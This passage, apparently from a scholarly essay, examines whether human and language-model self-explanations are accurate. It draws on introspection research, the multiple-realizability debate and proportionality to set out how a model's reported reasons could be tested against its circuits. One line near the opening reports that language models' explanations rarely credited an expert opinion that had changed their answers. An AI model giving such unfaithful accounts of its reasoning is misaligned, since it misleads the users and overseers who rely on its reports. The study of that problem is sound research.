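In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named the first example of a category that came to mind. Learning pairs such as "ocean-moon" doubled the frequency of related answers, such as "Tide" for a detergent, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Eftekharizadeh found a similar omission in language models, whose explanations rarely credited the expert's opinion that had changed their answers.

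Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their own behaviour by judging which causes are plausible, using theories shared within their culture, rather than by remembering what caused it. For example, someone might say they preferred a pair of stockings for its finer knit, but not for its place at the end of the table. Such reports are true only when the real cause happens to be plausible.

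The theory predicts that observers should identify what influenced people's judgments as accurately as the people themselves. Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested this with a job application from a woman who wanted to be a counsellor. They varied five facts about the situation, such as whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee at her interview. Readers judged her on four qualities and said how each fact had influenced them. Observers who had not seen the application guessed how such facts would influence them. For her intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects of the five facts, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For her likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about equally well. Each correlation rests on only five facts, so the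 figures are rough, but the readers had no clear advantage on any of the four qualities. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness, in which a correct report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

### Objections to Nisbett and Wilson

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 with *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*. Its abstract on PhilArchive lists their complaints, including unsuitable statistical tests, a wrong definition of causality, and a thesis that, as stated, no result could refute. The last complaint is understandable, because if a false report shows that people lack access to the causes of their behaviour, and a true report shows only that their theory was right by luck, then every report supports the thesis. The comparison with observers largely answers this objection, because it would count against the thesis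 if people consistently described their own decisions better than well-informed observers did.

Ericsson and Simon accepted most of the findings but thought their own model predicted them. In many of the experiments, each person saw only one version of the situation, and the experimenters asked why that person had behaved differently from people who saw another version. Nobody could answer that from memory, because they had never made that comparison. Other questions, such as "Why do you suppose you did?", invited speculation, and people could answer without trying to remember anything.

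They also thought that most of the experimenters had waited too long before asking. Nisbett and Wilson had written that in almost all the research they described, experimenters asked immediately, often within seconds. Both could be right about some experiments, since an intervening task can clear short-term memory in a few seconds. But delay is a poor explanation of the stocking study, where the interviewer asked for reasons as soon as the person announced a choice. The objection about what people had heeded is more convincing there, because a shopper comparing fabrics has no reason to attend to how a pair's position affects her judgment.

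Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, questioned whether position itself was the cause. The shoppers may have gone along the row from left to right, comparing each pair with the best so far. If they did, and each comparison between identical stockings was random with even odds, the last pair would be chosen 50 percent of the time, because it has to win only one comparison. The third pair has to win two, so it would be chosen 25 percent of the time, and the first two pairs have to win three each, so each would be chosen 12.5 percent of the time. A sample of 52 people is too small to distinguish these rates from the ones observed.

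If this is what happened, a shopper who denied choosing a pair for its position would have been right about her procedure, even though the order of the comparisons changed the odds of her choosing it. She would still have been wrong if she said that her pair had a finer knit than the others. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues more generally that critics of introspection have tested whether people know the causes of their decision process, when they should have tested whether people know the process. That may be a fair defence of introspection, but it is a weaker defence of the shoppers' answers, at least if giving a reason for a choice means naming a cause of it, which philosophers dispute.

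### Stating the weights behind a choice

People can also describe a decision more exactly by saying how much each feature of the options counted. Psychologists had already tested such claims in clinicians who diagnosed patients and stockbrokers who rated shares. They estimated from each expert's judgments how much weight he gave each indicator, and found serious discrepancies with the weights he reported. Nisbett and Wilson noted that almost all of these studies still found some agreement. They attributed it to training, since an expert who has learned which indicators ought to matter can list them without examining his own decisions.

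In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested the question with better models of how people choose. In their main studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or two films to watch. The options differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. Afterwards, the participants rated how much weight they had given each attribute and said which of several methods they had used to choose.

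The traditional model of such choices gives each option a value

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where x₁ is the option's score on the first attribute, w₁ is the weight the person gives to that attribute, and so on. The person tends to choose the option with the higher value. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone chooses in this way, so they could have mistaken an accurate description of a simpler method for an error. Morris and colleagues also fitted models in which people simplify the calculation, for instance by considering only one attribute, and found that the traditional model was the best description of only 40 percent of participants. Before relying on the fitted models, they simulated choosers with known weights and methods and checked that the fitting procedure recovered them.

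The correlation between the weights a participant reported and the fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were less reliable about their method. Between 35 and 47 percent identified the best-fitting method in full, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no measured trait, including how insightful participants thought they were, reliably predicted it.

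These results surprised specialists. When 147 decision scientists were asked to predict the average correlation for homes, their mean estimate was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted a higher value.

Morris and colleagues then ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. They showed each of several hundred new participants all the choices of one earlier participant, and paid these observers according to how accurately they described that person's weights and method. The people who had made the choices did better, even though they were not paid for accuracy. Their average correlation was higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, and they were more likely to identify the method. Observers of similar age and background to the person they observed did no better than other observers. This suggests that people were not just relying on private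 theories about themselves, such as a Manhattan resident's assumption that she cares more about location than space, because similar observers should have shared some of those theories.

This is good evidence that people can know something about their own decisions without working it out from their behaviour or from shared theories. The shoppers with the stockings may still have known no more than Nisbett and Wilson thought. The attributes in the newer studies were in plain view, and the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Ericsson and Simon's model would predict both results, because people had to heed the attributes of a home to compare them, but could choose a pair of stockings without heeding its position.

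Researchers have since used the same method on language models. It compares reports with a choice model fitted to behaviour, so it requires no information about the inside of the person or the language model. If a participant reports that size mattered most, but her choices hardly varied with size, her report is wrong. Newell and Simon likewise judged reports of a procedure against a procedure, and Nisbett and Wilson judged reports of influence against measured influence. People could still be wrong when their reports were judged against a standard at the same level.

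The standard can also be wrong. Two choice methods may fit the same 100 choices almost equally well, and a participant who reports the one that fits slightly worse may have used it. More choices, or a record of which attributes she looked at and in what order, could help to distinguish the two.

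## Multiple realizability and the independence of psychology

The psychologists who tested people's verbal reports did not have to look inside a brain. In the 1960s and 1970s, philosophers offered a reason to think psychologists might never have to. They argued that mental states such as pain and hunger, like algorithms, are multiply realizable, meaning that the same state can occur in many kinds of physical system. If they were right, describing someone as hungry or in pain is not just another way of describing neurons. This leaves open whether evidence about neurons can count against such a description. The same question arises when researchers compare a model's self-explanation with a circuit.

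### Putnam's case against the identity theory

In the 1950s and 1960s, identity theorists proposed that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, just as temperature is the average kinetic energy of molecules. Some critics objected that people know when they are in pain without knowing anything about their brains. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) rejected this objection because a person can also know that a stove is hot without knowing that molecules exist, even though temperature is molecular kinetic energy.

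Putnam's own objection was empirical. An identity theorist has to find a physical-chemical state of the brain that occurs in every creature in pain and in no other creature, whether mammal, reptile, octopus or extraterrestrial. Putnam allowed that there might be such a state, since octopuses and mammals evolved nearly identical eyes from different kinds of cells. But identity theorists made the same claim about every psychological state, so one counterexample would refute them. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that someone could find one, perhaps hunger, which an octopus and a mammal can share although its physical basis differs between them.

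He proposed that pain is a functional state, which means that its relations to inputs, outputs and other internal states make it pain. He imagined describing an organism by a table that gives two sets of probabilities:

- P(next state | present state, sensory input)
- P(movement | present state, sensory input)

The table doesn't specify what the states are physically made of. Thirst, for example, might be a state that tends to arise when an animal lacks water, makes drinking more likely, and ends once the animal has drunk enough. Putnam pointed out that people already recognise thirst in animals in roughly this way. Similar behaviour is a reason to suspect similar functional organisation, but a much weaker reason to suspect similar chemistry.

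An identity theorist could still reply that hunger is a single physical state, namely "the octopus state or the mammal state". Putnam wrote that nobody had to take this reply seriously, but he didn't explain why.

### Fodor on money and psychological laws

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, gave a reason. He asked what it would take to reduce a law of psychology or economics to physics. Suppose the law is that situations of kind S₁ bring about situations of kind S₂. On the account of reduction that Fodor was attacking, a physicist would need three further laws:

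- S₁ ↔ P₁
- S₂ ↔ P₂
- P₁ → P₂

The two with double arrows are "bridge laws", which match each kind in the higher-level science with a kind in physics. Together with the physical law P₁ → P₂, they imply that S₁ brings about S₂.

Fodor's example was Gresham's law in economics, the principle that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other. Reducing this law to physics would require a physical kind that includes all monetary exchanges and nothing else. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. A physical description of them all would be what Fodor called "wildly disjunctive", a long list joined by "or". It would also have to cover every possible form of money, because a law must hold for possible cases as well as actual ones,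 so a list written in 1974 would have had to include payment by mobile phone.

Fodor accepted that every exchange of money is a physical event. He called this view token physicalism, and distinguished it from type physicalism, the view that every kind of thing a science studies is a physical kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates the terms with the string "1 1 2", which contains two types of numeral but three tokens. Two people who share a belief have two tokens of one type of mental state. Each token may be a brain state, even if the two brain states have little in common.

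Fodor then considered what happens if we accept the long list. The bridge statement becomes

S₁ ↔ P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ

and S₂ gets a similar list, P*₁ or P*₂ or … or P*ₙ. If the psychological law has no exceptions, a physical law will connect each item on the S₁ list with some item on the S₂ list. It is then true that whenever something on the first list happens, something on the second follows. Fodor denied that this statement is itself a law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat. He did not think it a further law that "sunlight on green plants or friction" causes "carbohydrate synthesis or heat".

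This account also explains how psychological laws can have exceptions even though the laws of physics have none. Suppose that no physical law connects P₃ with anything on the S₂ list. A person whose S₁ state is P₃ will then fail to reach S₂, and physiologists can explain why. *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996) gives a similar example from computing. A glitch in a program explains an error on every machine that runs it, whatever the hardware, but a programmer who looks only at the code can't explain an error caused by vibration.

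An example from Pylyshyn, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows what psychologists would lose without their own kinds. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, rushes to a phone and dials 9, then 1. Almost anyone can predict that the next digit will be 1, because the pedestrian wants help and knows the emergency number. A physiologist could trace the nerve signals and muscle contractions in this one case, but people can learn the number, find out about an accident and press a key in countless ways. The physical events may have nothing in common from one case to the next, but "I was calling for help" describes what the cases share.

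### Two kinds of autonomy

Many philosophers and psychologists took these arguments to show that psychology can do without neuroscience. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) argues that they conflated two claims. Ontological autonomy is the claim that psychological kinds cannot be identified with neural kinds. Methodological autonomy is the claim that psychologists can and should study the mind without evidence from the brain. McGrath and Russin think that multiple realizability, given some plausible assumptions, supports ontological autonomy but not methodological autonomy.

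They use chess to show why. A piece is a pawn because of its starting position and legal moves, not its shape or material, so people can play with a traditional set, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer. Someone who already knows the rules and wants to play better will learn nothing by examining the pieces. But an observer trying to work out the rules could learn a good deal. The pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, which suggests that they all move in the same way. Coconuts might not provide this clue, but it is still useful to someone watching a game with an ordinary set.

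Psychologists are in the observer's position, since nobody has given them the rules of the mind. The example shows that methodological autonomy doesn't follow from multiple realizability, but it doesn't show that physical evidence is always useful or easy to interpret. An observer might notice, for instance, that half the pieces are black and half white, and wrongly conclude that a black knight moves differently from a white one. To find out which physical differences matter, the observer has to compare them with the moves. McGrath and Russin acknowledge that there may be other arguments for studying the mind without the brain.

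Fodor's 1974 argument doesn't require methodological autonomy. He wrote that the point of reduction is to explain the physical mechanisms by which events conform to the laws of the higher-level sciences, and he expected physiologists to explain the exceptions to those laws. But in 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that artificial neural networks are at best "mere implementations" of symbolic thought, so psychologists can learn little from them. McGrath and Russin reply that this objection uses "implementation" in two senses. In the strict sense, someone has specified every step in advance, as with the rules of chess, and a system that breaks the rules is playing another game. Psychological theories rarely specify every step. Linguists may find that a network builds sentences from something like grammatical structure, but in a way that leads them to revise their theory of grammar. The network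 would then be an implementation in a looser sense, and linguists would have learned from it.

### Kim and the two kinds of jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted multiple realizability for the sake of argument but argued, against Fodor, that if mental states have very different physical bases, there can be no unified science of them.

Kim's example is jade, which consists of two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green. They then discover that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so they can no longer treat "jade is green" as well confirmed. Philosophers call a generalisation projectible if observed cases give some reason to expect the same in the next case. Kim thought that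 laws must be projectible and that "jade is green" is not, because it combines two laws, one about jadeite and one about nephrite.

Block illustrates the problem with a medical example. Suppose ibuprofen has helped every one of 50,000 people with arthritis. Each of them also has "arthritis or lupus". If their cases confirmed that ibuprofen helps people with arthritis or lupus, they would also confirm that it helps people with lupus, although none of the data concern lupus.

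Kim then supposed that pain depends on one physical state in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. By natural law, a creature would be in pain exactly when it had the human state, the reptile state or the Martian state. Fodor held that a list like this is unfit to appear in a law. Kim asked why pain should be any better, since it occurs in exactly the same cases. If psychologists established that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, and this were true because of the wiring of the human brain, they would have no reason to expect it of Martians with different wiring.

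If both pain and the list can appear in laws, Fodor's objection to reduction fails. If neither can, there are no general laws of pain for psychologists to discover. Kim preferred the second option. He thought that psychology divides into separate psychologies of humans, reptiles and so on, and that each reduces to the physiology of its own species in what he called a "local reduction".

One might object that any kind can be described as a list. Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet "emeralds are green" can still be a law. Kim replied that African and non-African emeralds are alike in the ways that matter to their colour. His argument therefore applies only where the realizers differ in ways that affect the generalisation, and showing that they do requires evidence.

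The title of Loewer's (2009) *Why is there anything except physics?* comes from a question Fodor asked while defending his view against Kim. If physical mechanisms can differ so much, it is puzzling that they ever obey the same higher-level laws. Sometimes the explanation is straightforward. People use as money whatever others will accept as payment, and engineers reject calculators that give wrong answers. These pressures make different mechanisms alike in some respects but not in others. Two makes of calculator will agree on 17 × 45, but one may round a long decimal while the other truncates it. How far a generalisation extends therefore depends on what made the mechanisms alike.

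The same caution applies to evidence about self-explanations. Morris and colleagues found that people could report fairly accurately how much weight they had given to each feature of a home. The processes that make human reports accurate may have no counterpart in a language model, so this finding is not much evidence that a model can do the same, and researchers have to test the model itself.

Kim's argument gives no reason to dismiss a report that someone is in pain. He admitted that the argument eliminates pain as a single property shared by all species, but insisted that there are still pains. His position is milder than eliminativism, the view that everyday psychology is a false theory whose terms refer to nothing.

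### Comparing mind and brain at the same grain

Opponents of Putnam and Fodor also questioned whether mental states are multiply realized. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, call Putnam's notion of a brain state a "philosopher's fiction". Neuroscientists seldom try to specify the physical-chemical state of a brain. They more often ask which areas are active, and they identify those areas partly by function. They also compare areas across species. Korbinian Brodmann, who mapped 47 areas of the human cortex in the early twentieth century, studied 55 species and used the same numbers for areas that he thought corresponded.

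Neuroscientists have also learned about human vision from monkeys. In the early 1980s, Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin used the effects of brain damage in monkeys to distinguish two visual pathways, one for identifying an object and one for locating it. Later research found many more connections between the pathways than this division suggests. Even so, Bechtel and Mundale doubt that anyone would have proposed the division from behaviour alone. If they are right, psychologists changed their account of the steps involved in seeing because of evidence about the brain, a practice that methodological autonomy would discourage.

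Bechtel and Mundale think multiple realizability seemed obvious because philosophers described mental states such as hunger so coarsely that humans and octopuses could share them, but described brains so finely that even two human brains would differ. If we describe both minds and brains coarsely, humans and octopuses have the same mental state, and the brain activity that leads each to seek food may count as the same too. If we describe both minds and brains finely, their brain states differ, but so does their hunger, since they look for different foods in different ways. Either way, one kind of mental state goes with one kind of brain state. Bechtel and Mundale add that the right level of detail depends on the purpose of the comparison, so it makes little sense to ask whether two states are the same without specifying in what respect.

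The rule is harder to apply than it sounds. *What is "the grain problem"?*, a post on a philosophy blog, points out that we can easily arrange psychological abilities from coarse to fine, for example from vision to colour vision to colour vision with three types of receptor. It is much less clear which descriptions of the brain belong at each step. If we are free to adjust the psychological description and the brain description until they match, we will never find a case of multiple realization, whatever the facts are.

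According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Carrie Figdor collected brain-imaging studies in which different areas were active in different people doing the same task, or in one person doing it twice. She argued that some of these are genuine cases of multiple realization. Lawrence Shapiro objected that Bechtel and Mundale had compared only brain areas that species inherited from a common ancestor. A better test would look for similar abilities in brains that differ.

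Artificial neural networks make the identity theory harder to defend. One could still defend it by describing the human prefrontal cortex so coarsely that part of a network counted as the same "brain area" because it did the same job. McGrath and Russin call this a pyrrhic victory, because the brain area would then be a functional kind that can occur in neurons or in silicon, which is what Putnam had claimed about mental states.

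McGrath and Russin also reject Bechtel and Mundale's argument from scientific practice. According to that argument, neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology if mental states were multiply realized, and since it is plainly relevant, they are not multiply realized. The chess example counts against this argument too, because the shape of the pieces can help an observer learn the rules even though people can also play chess with coconuts.

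### When two realizations count as different

Shapiro asked which physical differences produce different realizations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his 2000 paper, he begins with two corkscrews that differ only in colour. These don't count as different realizations of a corkscrew, because colour doesn't affect how they remove corks. He says the same of a steel corkscrew and an otherwise identical aluminium one, since both metals are suitable for the job. A device that forces air under the cork through a hollow needle would be a better candidate for a different realization.

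Shapiro then posed a dilemma. If two devices share most of the properties that enable them to do their job, they are not different realizations. If they share few of these properties, few laws will apply to both, and those laws will be "numbingly dull", such as that mousetraps can catch mice. Neither case gives Fodor what he wanted, which was a single kind with different realizers and its own interesting laws.

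In 2012, Shapiro and Thomas Polger turned this idea into criteria. They start from two things that one science puts in the same kind and another science puts in different kinds, as a psychologist and a neuroscientist might. They then add two requirements:

- The features that lead the lower-level science to separate the two things must be among the features that lead the higher-level science to group them together. The two things must be, in their phrase, "differently the same".
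- The differences that the lower-level science finds must go beyond the individual differences that the higher-level science already recognises.

Polger and Shapiro apply the criteria to camera eyes like ours and the compound eyes of insects, which use different light-sensitive chemicals. Both kinds of eye do the same thing in the same way when described coarsely, but in finer detail they respond to different ranges of light, so they do different things in different ways. Shapiro had reached a similar verdict about an experiment in which researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The animals could see, but less well than normal ferrets. In Shapiro's view, their unusual brains explained only the difference in their vision. He and Polger conclude that multiple realization is relatively rare.

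Kenneth Aizawa replied that one difference between realizers can compensate for another, leaving the higher-level property exactly the same. A long wire can have the same resistance as a short one of the same metal if it is thicker. The law that relates the current in either wire to its resistance and the voltage isn't dull. The wires seem to meet both added requirements, although few scientists would class them as different kinds of thing. Carl Gillett objected that Shapiro compares properties of the same object, while scientists usually explain the properties of a whole by those of its parts, as when they explain a model's behaviour by its attention heads.

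The criteria are useful for comparing networks even if Polger and Shapiro are wrong about how rare multiple realization is. Suppose two models add by working through the columns of digits and carrying, but store the carried digit in different attention heads. This difference is irrelevant to the claim "I carried the one", just as a corkscrew's colour is irrelevant to how it removes corks. A third model might look up every sum in a stored table. It also adds, but it differs from the others in the features that enable it to add. The three models therefore realize addition in two ways, and "I carried the one" is true of only the first two. Researchers who find several circuits for the same behaviour have to decide in the same way whether the differences count as multiple realization.

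### Consequences for self-explanations

Leaving out the implementation does not make a self-explanation false. "I carried the one" could be true of a child, a cash register or a language model, so it is not a claim about neurons, gears or attention heads. Even if multiple realizability were false and carrying were identical to one kind of physical process, a person could report the carrying correctly without mentioning that process, just as Putnam's observer can say that the stove is hot without mentioning molecules.

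Lower-level evidence can count against a self-explanation even if the explanation doesn't mention the implementation. A man who says he paid for dinner hasn't said whether he used cash, a card or a cheque, and Fodor was surely right that payment is not a physical kind. But if no money left his wallet or any of his accounts, he didn't pay. Likewise, if a model carried the one, some state inside it must have recorded that a column came to ten or more, and that state must have affected the next digit. Interchange interventions can provide evidence about whether there was such a state. Failing to find one is weaker evidence against the self-explanation than finding another procedure that accounts for the answer, because the researchers may have looked in the wrong place, as someone checking the man's payments might overlook an account.

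To show that a report and a circuit conflict, researchers have to describe both at the same grain. If they describe the circuit only as "adding two numbers", it will agree with any report of how the model adds. If they describe it as a list of heads and vectors, no ordinary report will match it. Either way, the choice of description settles the result in advance. Researchers should therefore take the grain from the report and decide what it commits the model to before they examine the circuit. This also makes Bechtel and Mundale's rule easier to follow. There may be no general scale for comparing descriptions of minds with descriptions of mechanisms, but researchers can ask whether the network contains a counterpart for each step a particular report mentions. Whether a finer description would make a better explanation is a separate question, which philosophers discuss in terms of proportionality.

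Sometimes a report is too vague to determine how closely a mechanism must match it. "I carried the one" might mean only that an excess from one column went into the next. It might also mean that the model followed the school method, finishing each column before starting the one to its left. A network that added all the columns at once and then corrected them for any excess would fit the looser meaning but not the stricter one. Researchers who found such a network would have to settle which meaning to test before they could call the report false. They could ask the model whether it finished the units before starting on the tens, and a "yes" would give them a more definite claim to compare with the circuit.

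## When a coarse explanation is better than a detailed one

A self-explanation can leave out the implementation and still be true, but a speaker could also defend a vague one, such as "I considered everything and picked the best option", by saying that it describes a higher level. We need a test that separates explanations that omit only irrelevant detail from those that are merely vague. Philosophers developed the best-known tests partly in response to an argument that mental states never cause anything.

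### The exclusion argument

Kim, the defender of local reduction, also made this more general argument. Suppose a man has a headache and reaches for an aspirin.

1. Some state of his brain and nerves is enough to make his arm move.
2. The headache is not identical to that physical state, since creatures with different brains could have headaches too.
3. Apart from rare coincidences, such as two bullets striking a target at once, an effect does not have two separate causes that are each enough to produce it.

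It seems to follow that the headache did not make his arm move. Kim preferred to avoid this conclusion by rejecting the second step wherever a local reduction was possible. The argument also seems to apply outside psychology. A language model's weights and input are enough to produce the answer "Rome", so by the same argument its knowledge of the Colosseum would play no part in causing that answer.

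### Red and scarlet

Stephen Yablo replied in 1992 that a mental state and its physical basis do not compete in this way. *Proportionality* (2021) retells his example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets, who sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but nobody would conclude that its being red was irrelevant, because being scarlet is a way of being red. Yablo thought that being in a certain brain state is likewise a way of having a headache. His reply depends on this comparison, and a critic could object that we understand why anything scarlet must be red, but not why anyone in that brain state must have a headache.

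Yablo also thought that "red" explains the peck better than "scarlet" does, because it is more proportional to the effect, meaning that it is specific enough and no more specific than it needs to be. It meets two conditions:

- If the target had been some colour other than red, Sophie would not have pecked, so "coloured" would be too general.
- If the target had been red but not scarlet, she would still have pecked, so "scarlet" is too specific.

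Proportionality does not always favour the coarser description. If Sophie's trainers had taught her to peck only at scarlet, "red" would be too general.

Some philosophers, including Christian List and Peter Menzies, hold that a cause must be proportional to its effect, and therefore that the scarlet colour did not cause the peck at all. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* argues that nobody should rely on this requirement to answer Kim. The requirement does seem too strict. Elliott Sober and Lawrence Shapiro imagine a quantity Y that depends on a quantity X, so that Y is 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. X = 3 is more specific than Y = 6 requires, but if X is 3, it would be absurd to deny that this caused Y to be 6.

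Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, instead uses proportionality to choose between causal claims that may all be true, preferring the one that more fully describes what the effect depends on. "The scarlet colour made Sophie peck" is true but leaves out that crimson would have worked too. A chart of every shade, marked to show which ones make her peck, would be as informative as "red" but longer. Proportionality therefore allows us to use the coarse description but does not prove the detailed one wrong.

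A description can also cover more cases and explain less. Laura Franklin-Hall supposes that the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles her chin or stimulates her brain electrically. "A red target, a tickle or electrical stimulation made her peck" would then be true, but a poor explanation. Woodward answers that these are separate causes, which an experimenter can change one at a time. A blindfold would block the effect of the red target but not of the tickle, and a description that lumps them together omits this. The self-explanation "Something in the prompt made me choose (X)" has the same fault. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, it covers both the facts in the question and the expert's opinion, so it doesn't identify which of them mattered.

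### Conditional irrelevance

The chart of shades suggests a more general test. Let H be a high-level variable, such as whether the target is red, let L be a more detailed variable, such as its exact shade, and let E be the effect. Woodward calls L conditionally irrelevant to E, given H, when three things are true:

- Changing H can change E.
- Changing L can change E.
- Once H has a fixed value, further changes in L that leave H at that value make no difference to E.

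Woodward assumes for convenience that the value of L settles whether E happens, but notes that the idea extends to chances. The third condition then becomes

P(E | set L to l) = P(E | set L to l′)

for any two low-level states l and l′ that both give H the same value. The word "set" means that an experimenter puts the system into the state. A correlation observed in passing is not enough.

Conditional irrelevance requires all low-level states that give H the same value to have the same effect on E. This is a stronger condition than multiple realizability, which requires only that different low-level states can give H the same value.

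Describing the positions and speeds of all the molecules in a gas takes an enormous number of variables, but given the gas's temperature, pressure and volume, almost all of that detail is irrelevant to how the gas behaves as a whole. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff make a similar point about bulldozers, which engineers can model without modelling quarks. They add that physics could not exist as a science if such details did matter.

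Woodward claims only that a high-level explanation that passes the test is no worse than the detailed one. In practice, it may be the only one anyone can give. Richard Feynman, who helped create the theory that governs electrons, said in the 1950s that he didn't understand superconductivity, although it presumably follows from that theory. Similarly, a complete record of a language model's activity doesn't show which numbers could have been different without changing the answer. A good high-level explanation provides some of this information, and in that respect it is better than the record.

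### An invented example

Suppose two language models recommend films, and each explains a recommendation by saying, "I recommended it because it was a comedy." Each model has eight possible patterns of internal activity when it decides. Patterns 1 to 4 occur when the film is a comedy, and patterns 5 to 8 when it isn't. H is whether the film is a comedy, L is the pattern, and E is the recommendation. Each model chooses its words partly at random, so even the exact pattern determines only the probability of a recommendation. The numbers are made up.

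An experimenter puts Model A into each pattern many times and finds these chances:

| Model A | Chance of a recommendation, pattern by pattern | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy (patterns 1, 2, 3, 4) | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Not a comedy (patterns 5, 6, 7, 8) | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 |

The same experiment on Model B gives different results:

| Model B | Chance of a recommendation, pattern by pattern | Average |
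|---|---|---|
| Comedy (patterns 1, 2, 3, 4) | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Not a comedy (patterns 5, 6, 7, 8) | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.3 |

If the eight patterns are equally common, both models recommend 70 percent of comedies and 30 percent of other films. A user who knew only the genre could predict both models' recommendations equally well.

The explanation passes the test for Model A. Replacing pattern 1 with pattern 2, 3 or 4 makes no difference, while replacing it with any of patterns 5 to 8 lowers the chance from 0.7 to 0.3. Someone who knows that the film was a comedy would learn nothing more about the recommendation from the exact pattern.

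The explanation fails for Model B. Replacing pattern 1 with pattern 4 lowers the chance from 1.0 to 0.1, even though both are patterns for comedies. Replacing pattern 4 with pattern 5 raises it from 0.1 to 0.9, even though the model no longer treats the film as a comedy.

Model B may not need an explanation in terms of all eight patterns. Suppose that patterns 1, 2, 3 and 5 occur when the film is short, and the other four when it is long. The chance of a recommendation is then between 0.8 and 1.0 for short films and between 0.0 and 0.2 for long ones. Among short films, the average is 0.9 whether or not the film is a comedy, and among long films it is 0.1 either way. "I recommended it because it was short" would be just as coarse as the original explanation and much better. The mistake in the original explanation was naming the genre, which predicts the recommendations only because most of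 the comedies are short.

### Mechanism sketches

Passing this test would not satisfy the mechanists. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a functional account, which explains an ability by breaking it down into simpler ones, is an incomplete description of a mechanism. *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a short announcement of their paper, calls such accounts "elliptical mechanistic explanations". On this view, psychologists outline the mechanism and neuroscientists fill in the missing parts.

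Craver calls an outline of this kind a sketch. It has gaps, or it covers them with filler words such as "process", "control" and "regulate". He also distinguishes an account of how a system might work from an account of how it does work. A diagram of boxes and arrows can turn the right inputs into the right outputs, but Craver thinks it is only a redescription of the ability, or a guess about it, unless the boxes and arrows correspond to real parts and activities.

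In *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, Weiskopf (2020) replies that there are two ways to add detail to a psychological account. Psychologists can describe the same process more precisely, for instance by working out the form in which people store a list of words. This fills gaps in the account while staying within psychology. Researchers can also explain how the brain carries out one of the steps, but that answers a different question. We can explain a broken window by the stone that hit it without tracing every earlier cause back to the Big Bang. If an explanation were only a sketch until it included every lower level, most of neuroscience would consist of sketches too.

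Weiskopf's main example is Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, which includes a store that holds words by their sound and a process of silent rehearsal that refreshes it. People find it harder to recall words that sound alike, such as "man, cat, map, cab, can", than words that don't, such as "pit, day, cow, sup, pen". Similarity of meaning doesn't have this effect. If people have to repeat a word aloud while they read a list, similar sounds no longer make the list harder, presumably because people can't convert what they read into sound. Psychologists can thus interfere with one part of the process and get the specific change the model predicts. This makes the model more than a guess, even if nobody knows where in the brain the store is, or whether it has a single location.

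One example in Weiskopf's *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2020) is a model of object recognition whose cells fire in step because of links that work infinitely fast. Its designers knew that no such links exist. Weiskopf thinks the model can still explain recognition, because separate groups of neurons do sometimes fire in step, and the links stand in for whatever makes them do so. In *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Povich uses brain-imaging research to argue, against Weiskopf, that this model and two of Weiskopf's other examples are mechanism sketches.

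### What each side would require of a self-explanation

A mechanist would want each step in a model's self-explanation to correspond to something that particular parts of the network do. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets a standard of this kind, called explanatory faithfulness, for explanations of neural networks in general. It is the extent to which the intermediate states an explanation describes match the network's own, layer by layer. Model A's explanation could not meet this standard, because "it was a comedy" describes no sequence of steps.

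Weiskopf's position suggests instead that researchers should have several independent ways to detect what a self-explanation names, and that changing it should change the answer in a specific way. What the explanation names need not have a location of its own. For example, "I looked it up in my memory" might be acceptable even if nothing in the network resembles looking something up, as long as the phrase refers to a retrieval of information that researchers can detect and disrupt.

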